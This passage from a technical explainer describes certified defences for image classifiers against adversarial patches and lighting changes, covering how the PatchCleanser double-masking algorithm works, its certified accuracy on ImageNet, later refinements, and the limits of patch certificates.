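These certificates are statistical, because Li, Rimanic and colleagues estimated p_A from 100,000 random copies per picture and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that the estimate was wrong. They tested 500 pictures from each data set. The certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier, so a product that runs the plain network doesn't have this protection.

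The proof also ignores overexposure. It requires that brightening a picture by 0.4 and then darkening it by 0.4 restores the original. But a stored picture loses detail wherever brightening pushes pixels past the maximum value, and the formula has no clipping step to account for this. A buyer should ask whether a lighting certificate covers this loss.

For brightness alone, the grid is again the better choice. Testing a range of ±40 per cent takes 204 altered copies, which can include clipping, and the result applies to the network without smoothing. Smoothing is more useful when brightness and contrast vary together, because contrast factors can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so a grid leaves gaps between them.

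### Proving resistance to a patch

Neither method suits a rectangular patch whose contents the attacker chooses freely. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead covers parts of the picture with blank masks. If a mask hides the whole patch, the masked picture is identical to the clean picture under the same mask, so the patch's contents no longer matter.

Nobody knows where the patch is, so the masks have to be arranged so that at least one covers it in every possible position. For a patch p pixels wide and masks placed s pixels apart, each mask must be at least

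m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. A patch covering 2 per cent of a 224 × 224 picture is about 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions in each direction, the spacing is 33 pixels and the masks are 64 pixels wide. This gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8 per cent of the picture. Fewer masks would have to be larger and would hide more of the object.

One of the 36 masked copies is now free of the patch, but the defender doesn't know which. PatchCleanser finds out by adding a second mask:

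1. Classify the picture once with each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, output that answer.
2. Otherwise, find the most common answer and take each mask that led to a different one.
3. Add each of the 36 masks in turn to the picture with that first mask. If all 36 answers match the answer for the first mask alone, output it.
4. If no mask passes this test, output the most common answer from step 1.

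Suppose the picture shows a dog, and a patch makes the network answer "cat". The mask that covers the patch gives "dog", while most others give "cat". Adding any second mask to the one that covers the patch still gives "dog", so the defence outputs "dog". If another mask happens to give "fox" without hiding the patch, one of the second masks will hide the patch and give "dog". The defence then rejects "fox" because the answers differ.

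This reasoning assumes that the network recognises the dog under any two masks. The certificate therefore requires the network to classify the clean picture correctly with every combination of two masks. The step-by-step procedure can then never output a wrong label:

- A wrong answer can't be unanimous in step 1, because the mask that hides the patch gives the correct one.
- A wrong answer can't pass step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the correct answer.
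- If the most common answer is wrong, the mask that hides the patch passes step 3, so the defence never reaches step 4.

The 36 masks form 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks. Pairing a mask with itself is the same as using it once, so these 36 cases bring the total to 666 predictions per image. These predictions cover every position and every possible content of the patch, including any that an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence.

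### Certified accuracy

Xiang and colleagues got their best results with a Vision Transformer, a network that divides a picture into blocks and compares them with one another. Without a defence, it classified 84.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly.

| Largest patch on ImageNet | Clean accuracy with PatchCleanser | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the picture | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
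| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

The best earlier defence certified 26.0 per cent of pictures against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, with a clean accuracy of 54.6 per cent. Earlier defences needed networks in which each feature depends on only a small part of the picture, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The defence by Xiang and colleagues works with any classifier. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, it certified 89.1 per cent of pictures against a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the image.

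The defence is slow, averaging 672 milliseconds per ImageNet picture with 36 masks. A smaller set of masks reduced this to 79 milliseconds but lowered the certified accuracy for a 2 per cent patch to 44.3 per cent. Both times exceed the 33 milliseconds available per frame at 30 frames per second, so the defence would need several processors or have to skip frames.

Some pictures can't be certified because two masks hide the whole object. Other failures come from the network, and training can reduce them. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, train the network with masks that produce a high loss instead of random ones. They find the single mask with the highest loss, keep it in place and look for the worst second mask. This takes 71 predictions instead of the 666 needed to try every combination.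 For a 3 per cent patch on ImageNet, the method raised certified accuracy from 58.1 to 62.3 per cent.

*PatchCURE* (2023) applies double masking to a network's intermediate features as well as to the picture, to reduce computing time. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for classifiers that give one label per picture, and extended it to classifiers that give several. Work on the masks continues in *CertMask* (2025), which aims for optimal coverage, and *MRCert* (2026), which aims to certify pictures that already contain a patch. Newer accuracy figures can be compared with Saha and colleagues' 62.3 per cent only if they are for the same patch size, the same pictures and a similar network.

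*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for certified detection, which guarantees an alarm for every harmful patch but doesn't recover the correct label. The method can also certify pictures that the network misclassifies or labels differently under different masks, which earlier detection methods couldn't do. Detection is easier to prove than recovery of the correct label. When Xiang and colleagues gave an older detection method the same masks, it certified up to 74.3 per cent of ImageNet pictures against a 2 per cent patch. But an attacker can trigger the alarm on purpose, which may be enough to stop a vehicle with no driver to take over.

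### Where patch certificates stop

The defender has to assume a maximum patch size. Overestimating it does little harm to clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy gradually, but underestimating it invalidates the proof. In the example with 64-pixel masks placed 33 pixels apart, a patch 33 pixels wide can start one pixel before the second mask and end one pixel after the first, so no mask covers all of it.

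Certified accuracy also depends on the shape of the covered area. When Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle of up to 1 per cent of the picture, including long thin strips, they needed masks of six shapes. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures fell from 68.2 per cent for squares to 49.8 per cent for these rectangles.

Several separate patches are even harder to defend against than one patch of the same total area. Two patches of 1 per cent reduced certified accuracy to 45.8 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent for a single 2 per cent patch. A defence against K patches needs K masks to hide them, and the certificate has to cover every combination of up to 2K masks. With 36 mask positions, this takes 666 predictions for one patch, 66,711 for two and about 55 billion for ten specks of dirt. For ten specks, the network would also have to recognise images with 20 masks on them, which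 hide more than half of the scene.

Even one speck of real dirt on a lens is hard to mask, because it appears as a wide blur. The printed dot described earlier still changed pixels 80 pixels from its centre, so a mask would have to cover a square about 160 pixels wide. Certified accuracy on ImageNet had already fallen to 20.5 per cent for a patch 112 pixels wide.

Certified accuracy is also measured on a labelled test set, because the tester has to know a picture's correct label to certify it. If the test pictures resemble those in use, the 62.1 per cent figure estimates the share of new pictures that would be classified correctly whatever permitted patch was added, but it doesn't show whether a particular new picture is one of them.

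Like the norm-bounded certificates discussed earlier, a patch certificate remains valid for a trojaned network. A trigger consisting of a white square of 4 × 4 pixels can't change the defended system's answer on a certified picture. The certificate doesn't protect against a colour filter or a cartoon blended into the whole picture, because no mask removes them. A lighting certificate doesn't cover the white square.
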